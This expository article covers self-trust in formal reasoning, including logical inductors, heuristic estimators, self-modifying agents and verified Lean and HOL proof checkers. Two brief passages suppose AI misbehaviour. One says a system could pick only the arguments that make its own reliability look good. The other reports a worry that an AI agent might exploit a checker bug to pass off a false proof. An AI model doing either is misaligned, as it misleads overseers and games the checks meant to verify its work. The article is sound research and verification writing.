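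The theorem assumes that ZFC is consistent rather than proving it, and PA cannot rule out that the next check will find a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not very impressive alone, because a program that assumed every theory consistent until it saw a contradiction would do as well. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a fast program lists such theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

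The record never settles whether PA is consistent. The reasoner's probability for Con(PA), as for any sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of Con(PA) sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents and so on, spending at most a dollar in total. PA would never rule out that all of those shares would pay out.

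For a server that runs Goodstein sequences, the reasoner becomes nearly certain by day n that request n will get an answer. It never becomes certain that every request will, and the theorem doesn't establish how high a probability it eventually gives that claim. A verifier can use the reasoner to approve requests one at a time, but before deployment it has only a probability that every request will be answered, and it doesn't know how good that probability is.

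A reasoner can also learn from a track record to discount a misleading theory. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that the server searching for a contradiction in PA will eventually answer. A logical inductor based on PA learns to assign almost no probability to an answer within f(n) steps, for any computable f, though it still assigns some probability to an eventual answer. If the inductor is instead based on PA + ¬Con(PA), it becomes certain that the server will answer, because this is a theorem of the theory that settles its bets. Experience can therefore change how much the inductor relies on other theories, but it cannot reveal a false axiom in the theory it is based on.

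These guarantees apply only in the long run, so a verifier that must decide today has no guarantee about today's probability. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if we replaced its probabilities on any finite number of days with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues say the known bounds on how quickly their algorithm learns are poor, and call the result theoretically interesting but impractical.

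### Trusting one's own later beliefs

Logical inductors can trust their later beliefs in a way that Löb's theorem does not let a theory trust its own proofs. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p,

where "later" can be any suitably computable day in the future, and the approximation improves over time. The reasoner can think today that φ is unlikely and still accept that, if it later becomes more than 95% sure of φ, then φ is at least 95% likely. It also expects no predictable change of mind, since its present probability is close to the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

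The principle cannot hold exactly. Let L be the sentence "my probability for L on that later day will be below 50%". If the reasoner learned that its later probability would be at least 50%, it would know that L was false and should give L a probability near 0, not 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually over a small range. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as limiting the precision with which the present reasoner can refer to its later beliefs. The later probability of L ends up extremely close to 50%, so an imprecise reading doesn't reveal whether L is true.

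Instead of relying on a soundness proof, the reasoner expects to change its mind only for good reasons. This expectation is useful for a system that keeps the same learning method, but it does not cover a successor with a different one. It also provides almost no information about cases where the reasoner assigns very low probability to becoming confident later. A logical inductor also only forms beliefs and does not choose actions, so it cannot decide whether to build a successor.

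### Heuristic estimators

A record is little help with very rare failures. We would need about 2²⁵⁶ tests to find out whether a program outputs X on one input in 2²⁵⁶ or one in 2⁵¹². In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a way to estimate such probabilities from the program's structure. They want the estimate to explain why the program behaves as it does, as a proof might, but without a proof's certainty. One motive is to reason about machine learning systems too complex for proofs.

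The starting point is a common kind of argument in number theory. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know nothing about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, we treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities. This predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of such primes up to N, and infinitely many in total. Accounting for known relationships between the events raises the estimate by about 30%. The same method predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is wrong, because one number in each pair is even. The estimate therefore has to remain open to revision as people notice new relationships.

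Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the statement's probability. The estimator would trust itself if it changed its estimate of X when given only an argument that a convincing argument for X exists. A verifier could then change its estimate based on reasoning it had never seen, as people do when they hear that an expert has a good argument.

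They think that Löb's theorem does not apply directly to this kind of trust. The theorem requires the reasoner to have established the implication "if there is a convincing argument for X, then X is true." The estimator treats the existence of the argument as a reason to believe X. Another argument can defeat that reason, and the estimator need not give the implication a high probability.

They sketch how such an estimator might come to believe that ZFC is consistent.

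- ZFC proves that every finite set of its axioms has a proof of consistency in ZFC.
- An estimator that trusts itself would conclude that each finite set is almost certainly consistent.
- There are only as many finite sets of axioms as natural numbers, so the estimator could conclude that all of them are almost certainly consistent, and therefore that ZFC is. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms.

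This step goes from every individual case to the general claim, and no consistent theory can always take it. An estimator might, because it could withdraw the conclusion later. But ZFC would prove the first statement even if ZFC were inconsistent, so the argument would seem just as good until someone found the contradiction. Christiano and colleagues describe this part of their work as speculative. A default estimate would even favor inconsistency, because there are infinitely many possible proofs, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would.

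Nobody has yet found an estimator that meets even basic requirements, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. A good estimator could also be misled by a biased selection of correct arguments. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has become worse. A system that chose which arguments to present as evidence of its own reliability could exploit this.

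### Successors for agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximizes expected utility would not interfere with its own later decisions. They study updateless decision theory, introduced by Wei Dai, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a single plan that covers every possible observation. If a plan's usefulness depends only on outward behaviour, a plan that includes self-modification is never better than one that produces the same behaviour without it.

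That result involves little trust, because the agent has already made all its decisions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted parent agents to approve successors whose choices they cannot predict. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses each response only when the response is needed. Demski and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

| Assumption | What it requires |
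|---|---|
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying a later response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it and then responding that way anyway |
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot force further modifications |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects its own method of choosing to do at least as well as the best option, even before it knows which option that is |
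| Action Coordination | The later response that looks best alone is also the best one in combination with the agent's present action |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0 |

Suppose a modification would force the agent to give response r to some later observation. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth as much as some ordinary action followed by r, which is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action and a later response. Faith in Joint Argmax lets the agent expect at least that best value if its own method picks the later response. By the last two assumptions, its method will pick that response anyway. So some ordinary action is at least as good as the modification.

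This approach replaces the proof that a successor's reasoning is sound with an expectation about the quality of later choices. It assumes fairness and coordination, and each assumption can fail. Fairness fails if someone pays agents to run a particular program, whatever the program does. Coordination can fail in a simple game where an agent twice chooses between a green and a red button and doesn't remember its earlier choice. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is probably red, it will choose red. Always choosing green would be better, so the agent would have a reason to modify itself.

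Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as especially strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Their theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent might still modify itself when both options look equally good. The agent also judges everything by its own beliefs and goals, and the theorem gives it no reason to correct them if they are wrong.

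The proof also assumes that the agent's probabilities already reflect the relevant logical facts, including facts about its own calculations. Demski and colleagues propose replacing this assumption with logical induction. This is difficult because an updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They conjecture that extra conditions on these beliefs will allow a more realistic theorem.

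A 2026 proposal, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove this assumption. It first lets the agent's later choice fall short of the best option by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the proof, so a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The proposal then treats the agent as a learner that tests hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended choice and a promised reward. If the agent tracks the rewards accurately, its average error over many rounds approaches 0. The agent only has to be right about the events, rewards and comparisons that affect its choices, not about every logical question.

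The proposal still makes one structural assumption, that the agent's present action does not affect how likely it thinks each later response is. Suppose action A is worth 0.9 with one later response and 0.2 with another, while B is worth 0.8 and 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if the agent expects the poor response after A and the good one after B, it will value A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The proposal allows the agent to drop this assumption if it either accepts a weaker standard of optimality, based on a condition it can check for itself, or takes on a duty to explore its environment.

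An agent whose average error approaches 0 can still make rare, large errors. That may be acceptable for choices the agent can repeat, but one mistaken self-modification could replace the part of the agent that would have learned from the mistake. Demski and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has not yet seen all the consequences. Requiring the agent to explore carries a similar risk whenever an action cannot be undone.

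## Proof checkers that verify other proof checkers

A proof checker that accepts even one proof of 0 = 1 will also accept a proof of any other sentence. The people who write proof checkers would therefore like to prove that theirs never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Such a proof is long and tedious, so they want a proof checker to check it. Consistency strength limits which proof checkers can do so.

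Many proof checkers consist of a large program built around a small kernel. The large program helps users find proofs, but a proof counts only if the kernel has checked every step. A bug outside the kernel may waste a user's time, but it should not produce a false theorem. Most efforts to verify proof checkers therefore concentrate on the kernel.

### HOL Light and the axiom of infinity

In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, verified a detailed model of the kernel of HOL Light, which has only about 400 lines of code. HOL Light implements a version of higher-order logic, or HOL, with ten basic rules and three axioms. One of these, the axiom of infinity, says that there are infinitely many individuals. Harrison used HOL Light itself for the verification, because he knew it best. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL cannot prove Con(HOL) unless it is inconsistent,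 so he proved two similar results:

- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs describe a structure in which the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. HOL sorts objects into types, starting with truth values and individuals, and any two types have a type of functions from one to the other. Without the axiom of infinity, the structure can have a single individual, which makes every type finite. All the types together then fit inside any infinite set. Full HOL has an infinite set, so it can describe the whole structure.

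With the axiom of infinity, the individuals might be the natural numbers. The functions from numbers to truth values then form a larger type, the functions from that type to truth values a larger one, and so on. A set that holds all these types must be larger than each of them, and HOL cannot prove that such a set exists. The extra axiom provides one by stating that some set is larger than the set of natural numbers and larger than the set of all subsets of any set smaller than itself. ZF proves that such a set exists, so anyone who accepts ordinary set theory can accept the axiom.

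Neither result is quite what a user of HOL Light wants, since one covers a weaker logic and the other assumes a stronger one. Harrison says they cover most of the errors that worried him. Nearly all the past bugs in the code of HOL systems involved renaming variables, and these bugs led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input x and return a different variable, also called x, of another type. If a substitution gives both variables the same type, the function will return its input unless the kernel renames one of them. The code that prevents this is intricate, and Harrison was pleased to have finally convinced himself that it works.

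A bug in HOL Light could in principle have let it accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would show up in this one proof. Isabelle/HOL, a checker whose code is organized quite differently, can also recheck HOL Light's proofs. These are good reasons to discount an error in the code, but they don't protect against an inconsistency in the logic, because Isabelle/HOL implements a similar logic.

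Harrison's model left out definitions and simplified some features of OCaml, the language in which he wrote HOL Light. The one real gap he knew of was that OCaml programs can alter a string after creating it, which weakens the kernel's protection. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later added definitions to the proof in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also produced a version of the kernel in another language, CakeML, and proved that it follows the rules of the logic.

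### Milawa, where checkers get faster but not stronger

Milawa, a proof checker by Jared Davis, can approve its own replacements without a stronger logic, because it asks for a weaker guarantee. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, users may replace the entire checker with a new version if they supply a proof that the old version could already prove everything the new one can. For every sentence φ, the proof must establish

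Prov(new, φ) → Prov(old, φ).

A verifier in PRA can prove that every Π⁰₂ sentence provable in WKL0 is already provable in PRA, and Gödel's theorem does not rule this out. A new version of a checker that is related to the old one in this way may accept in one step an argument that would take the old version thousands, but it proves no new Π⁰₂ sentences. Checkers can be replaced this way indefinitely, each faster than the one before, without proving more of these sentences.

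Milawa must still infer φ from "the old version could prove φ". Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this step in general, so its rule for installing a new checker includes the step, much as Weaver's machine is allowed to act on a proof that a proof exists. Both rules are safe if the logic is Σ1-sound, but a checker using PA + ¬Con(PA) could approve any replacement, including one that accepted 0 = 1. Magnus Myreen and Davis proved in 2014 that Milawa is sound, down to the machine code that runs it. If Milawa's logic is consistent, this proof must use principles that go beyond that logic.

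In a 1995 survey that Fallenstein and Kumar cite, Harrison found that such methods had made some proofs significantly faster, but he found no case in which they had made an otherwise infeasible proof feasible. Later, a library for the proof checker Coq (now called Rocq) that replaces many small steps with one verified calculation played a key role in checking the four-colour theorem.

### Reflection in HOL

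Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to be able to infer φ from "HOL proves φ" within HOL, as Milawa's built-in rules allow for its own proofs. Kumar and his colleagues had already proved that whatever HOL proves is true in every structure that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds one such structure inside HOL and proves that φ means the same in that structure as it does outside. So if HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the structure, and therefore true.

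HOL needs an extra assumption to build the structure, as it did for Harrison. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar's earlier work assumed that HOL contains a model of set theory, and that the new work derives this from the simpler axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists. This axiom is stronger than HOL needs, but set theorists have studied it thoroughly.

With one inaccessible cardinal, HOL can justify trust in proofs that assume none. With n + 1 of them, each larger than the last, it can justify trust in proofs that assume n. An earlier checker, Nuprl, had a similar restriction. Each use of its reflection rule had a level, and the proof being reflected on could use the rule only at lower levels.

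Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install new versions of itself. If every version has to keep the same installer and proof checker, the designers need to establish only once that the checker is sound and that its conclusions are true. If a new version may change the installer too, each version has to trust proofs that later versions will accept. The number of inaccessible cardinals each version can assume then falls with each update, as the levels of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents do.

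Model polymorphism, the version of Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism that they implemented, makes the safety claim shrink at the same rate. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every version it leads to, will behave safely for t updates. Before installing v, the system requires a proof that, for every t,

if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Suppose the current version has to be safe for t + 1 updates, and there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals. That version can trust the proof about the new version, v, for t cardinals and conclude that v is safe for t updates. Installing v is the one remaining update. The new version can use the same argument for its own successors.

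Even for a claim about one file, the designers still have to make the strong set-theoretic assumption that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinite size, proves that they exist.

### How strong Lean's logic is

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every object has a type and the types belong to a rising series of universes.

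In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro recalls that he had earlier proved Lean's logic consistent relative to ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for each n. The proof translates types into sets, and each universe of types into the sets below some sufficiently large cardinal. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough for it.

Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to describe models of set theory inside the kind of type theory Lean uses. Lean can therefore prove, for each particular n, that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Here too, it cannot prove the claim for all n at once, because it would then prove its own consistency.

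For some theorems, a user of Lean needs more than consistency. Bresolin and Mamino imagine a mathematician who sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. This is a Π2 claim, so Lean's logic could be consistent and still prove it if it were false. They prove that Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of numbers and sets of numbers. The set theory would therefore also prove the conjecture, so a mathematician who accepts the set theory can accept the Lean proof.

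Their argument goes through one model in each direction.

- If the set theory proves φ, then φ holds in Werner's model inside Lean. Lean can prove that the numbers in the model correspond exactly to its own numbers, and likewise for sets of numbers, so Lean proves φ.
- If Lean proves φ, then φ holds in Carneiro's model inside set theory. The numbers in that model behave like the ordinary numbers of set theory, so the set theory proves φ.

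The choice of model matters because, if ZFC is consistent, Lean can also build a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), whose numbers include a false "proof" of a contradiction in ZFC. The comparison therefore has to use the translation that Lean's users have in mind when they write a statement about numbers. It also has to treat "infinitely many inaccessible cardinals", Bresolin and Mamino's description of their set theory, as a separate axiom for each n, stating that at least n exist. A single axiom stating that there are infinitely many would let the set theory prove the consistency of Lean's logic, an arithmetic sentence that Lean itself cannot prove.

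A Lean proof is harder to trust for someone who accepts ZFC but no inaccessible cardinals, because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses but the list does not show how many universes it uses. Hanson (2025), in *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs*, points out that a constructive proof of Con(PA) would appear to use no axioms. Counting universes gives an upper bound on consistency strength, but the bound may be far too high. In the same discussion, Kevin Buzzard recalls that Carneiro's program once found several universes in the proof of a trivial fact about finite sets. Carneiro thinks better methods could often show that a Lean proof needs no inaccessible cardinals, but he has not yet found a satisfactory one.

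Lean's logic remains strong even without most of its axioms. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean's logic with two universes can prove the consistency of ZF with only one additional assumption, that every statement is either true or false. Carneiro notes that it had been natural to expect much less strength without the axiom of choice or something similar. A short list of axioms is therefore poor evidence that a Lean proof assumes little.

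### Con-leche

Lean 4, the current version, added features that Carneiro's consistency proof did not cover. Most are only abbreviations, but some change the logic. Carneiro then wrote lean4lean, a second checker for Lean, in Lean itself so that he could prove theorems about its code. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. He has verified only part of it, but this work has already exposed a bug in the official kernel.

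Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, wanted a verified checker sooner. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes his first attempt, a checker that justified every step in set theory as it ran. Whenever it replaced one expression with another, it also proved that both stood for the same set. This would have turned each Lean proof into a proof in set theory, much as Sieg's program turns each WKL0 proof into a PRA proof. The checker worked for a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use.

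His next checker, con-leche, instead relies on one theorem that covers every proof in advance. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. By this theorem, as de Moura (2026) describes it in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, along the lines of Carneiro's. No such model can make 0 = 1 true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of it. Con-leche is also fast, executing about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel to check all of Mathlib.

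The official kernel checked the proof of this theorem, which assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Con-leche is meant to accept whatever Lean's rules allow, so an unconditional proof in Lean would amount to Lean proving its own consistency. De Moura, Lean's creator, states the assumption as consistency alone, which is enough for con-leche's Π1 theorems but not for the twin prime conjecture.

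The theorem covers con-leche's source code, but the compiler that turns it into machine code could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche from Lean into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, carries out the same checks. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so if both checkers accept a proof, a compiler error is very unlikely to be the reason.

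### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in full before relying on it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted the whole proof that day, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Nanoda, an independent checker without a consistency proof, took almost 28 minutes on 80 threads.

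The released versions of con-leche and con-ron at first could not check the proof because they did not support one of its definitions, but a newer version of con-leche did. Con-leche's theorem guarantees only that the proofs it accepts are good, not that it accepts every good proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, lists both con-leche and con-ron among the checkers used and certifies that the statement and the proof are correct.

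The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. In one version, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, the sentence gives an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of each whole number n, so a single number that broke the limit would refute the hypothesis. Consistency is therefore all that a verifier needs from the axioms. Someone who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist can still accept the result from con-leche if they believe that

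- the set theory behind con-leche's theorem is consistent;
- the official kernel was right to accept the proof of that theorem;
- the compiler and the computer ran con-leche correctly;
- the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.

### Axioms, code and statements

The beliefs in that list correspond to three things that can go wrong with a checked proof.

| What can fail | Example | What reduces the risk |
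|---|---|---|
| The axioms and rules | Early versions of HOL allowed a kind of definition that made the logic unsound | a consistency proof in a stronger theory, or a translation into a familiar one |
| The checker's code | A kernel fails to rename a variable | a proof that the code follows the rules, and several independent checkers |
| The formal statement | A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros | people who read the definitions |

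Consistency strength bears directly only on the axioms and rules. A proof that the code follows the rules need not come from a stronger theory. It has to show that whenever the program accepts a file, the file contains a proof permitted by the rules. This claim is about finite texts and does not depend on whether the rules are safe, so a theory much weaker than the checker's own logic may be able to prove it. The proof that con-ron carries out the same checks as con-leche is of this type, as are Milawa's proofs about its new versions. Gödel's theorem becomes an obstacle only when the proof must also show that the rules never lead to a contradiction.

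In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid proof because of a programming mistake. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) distinguishes this mistake from a fault in Lean's logic. Carneiro's consistency result could not have prevented it, because that result covers Lean's rules, not the program that applies them.

Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several independent programs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that this helps much. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and he considers the huge files these checkers need a burden. He prefers the design of HOL Light and Isabelle, in which the programming language lets only the kernel create theorems. However, De Moura reports that when an AI system searched Lean's kernel for further mistakes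 soon afterwards, the independent checker nanoda caught every one the search found. Independent checkers therefore seem worth running. Two programs can still fail on the same proof, though, and a verified checker justifies more confidence than a second unverified one.

The reasons for wanting verified checkers have also changed. Breitner says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug when it could not find a real proof. He has not seen an agent do this without being told to.

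None of these methods can show that the formal statement is the one people care about. In the slides for his 2006 talk, Harrison sets out the view that a mistake in the formal statement is more likely than a bug in the prover. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives the example of a statement that aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This could happen with a proof that a server never outputs X, if the formal definition of "output" left out error messages.

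A checked proof may also prove less than a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of these pieces of code do not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that they did.

The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is only a few lines long and was already in Mathlib, where specialists had examined it. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean must assign one. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.

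Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. According to the post, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the statement false.
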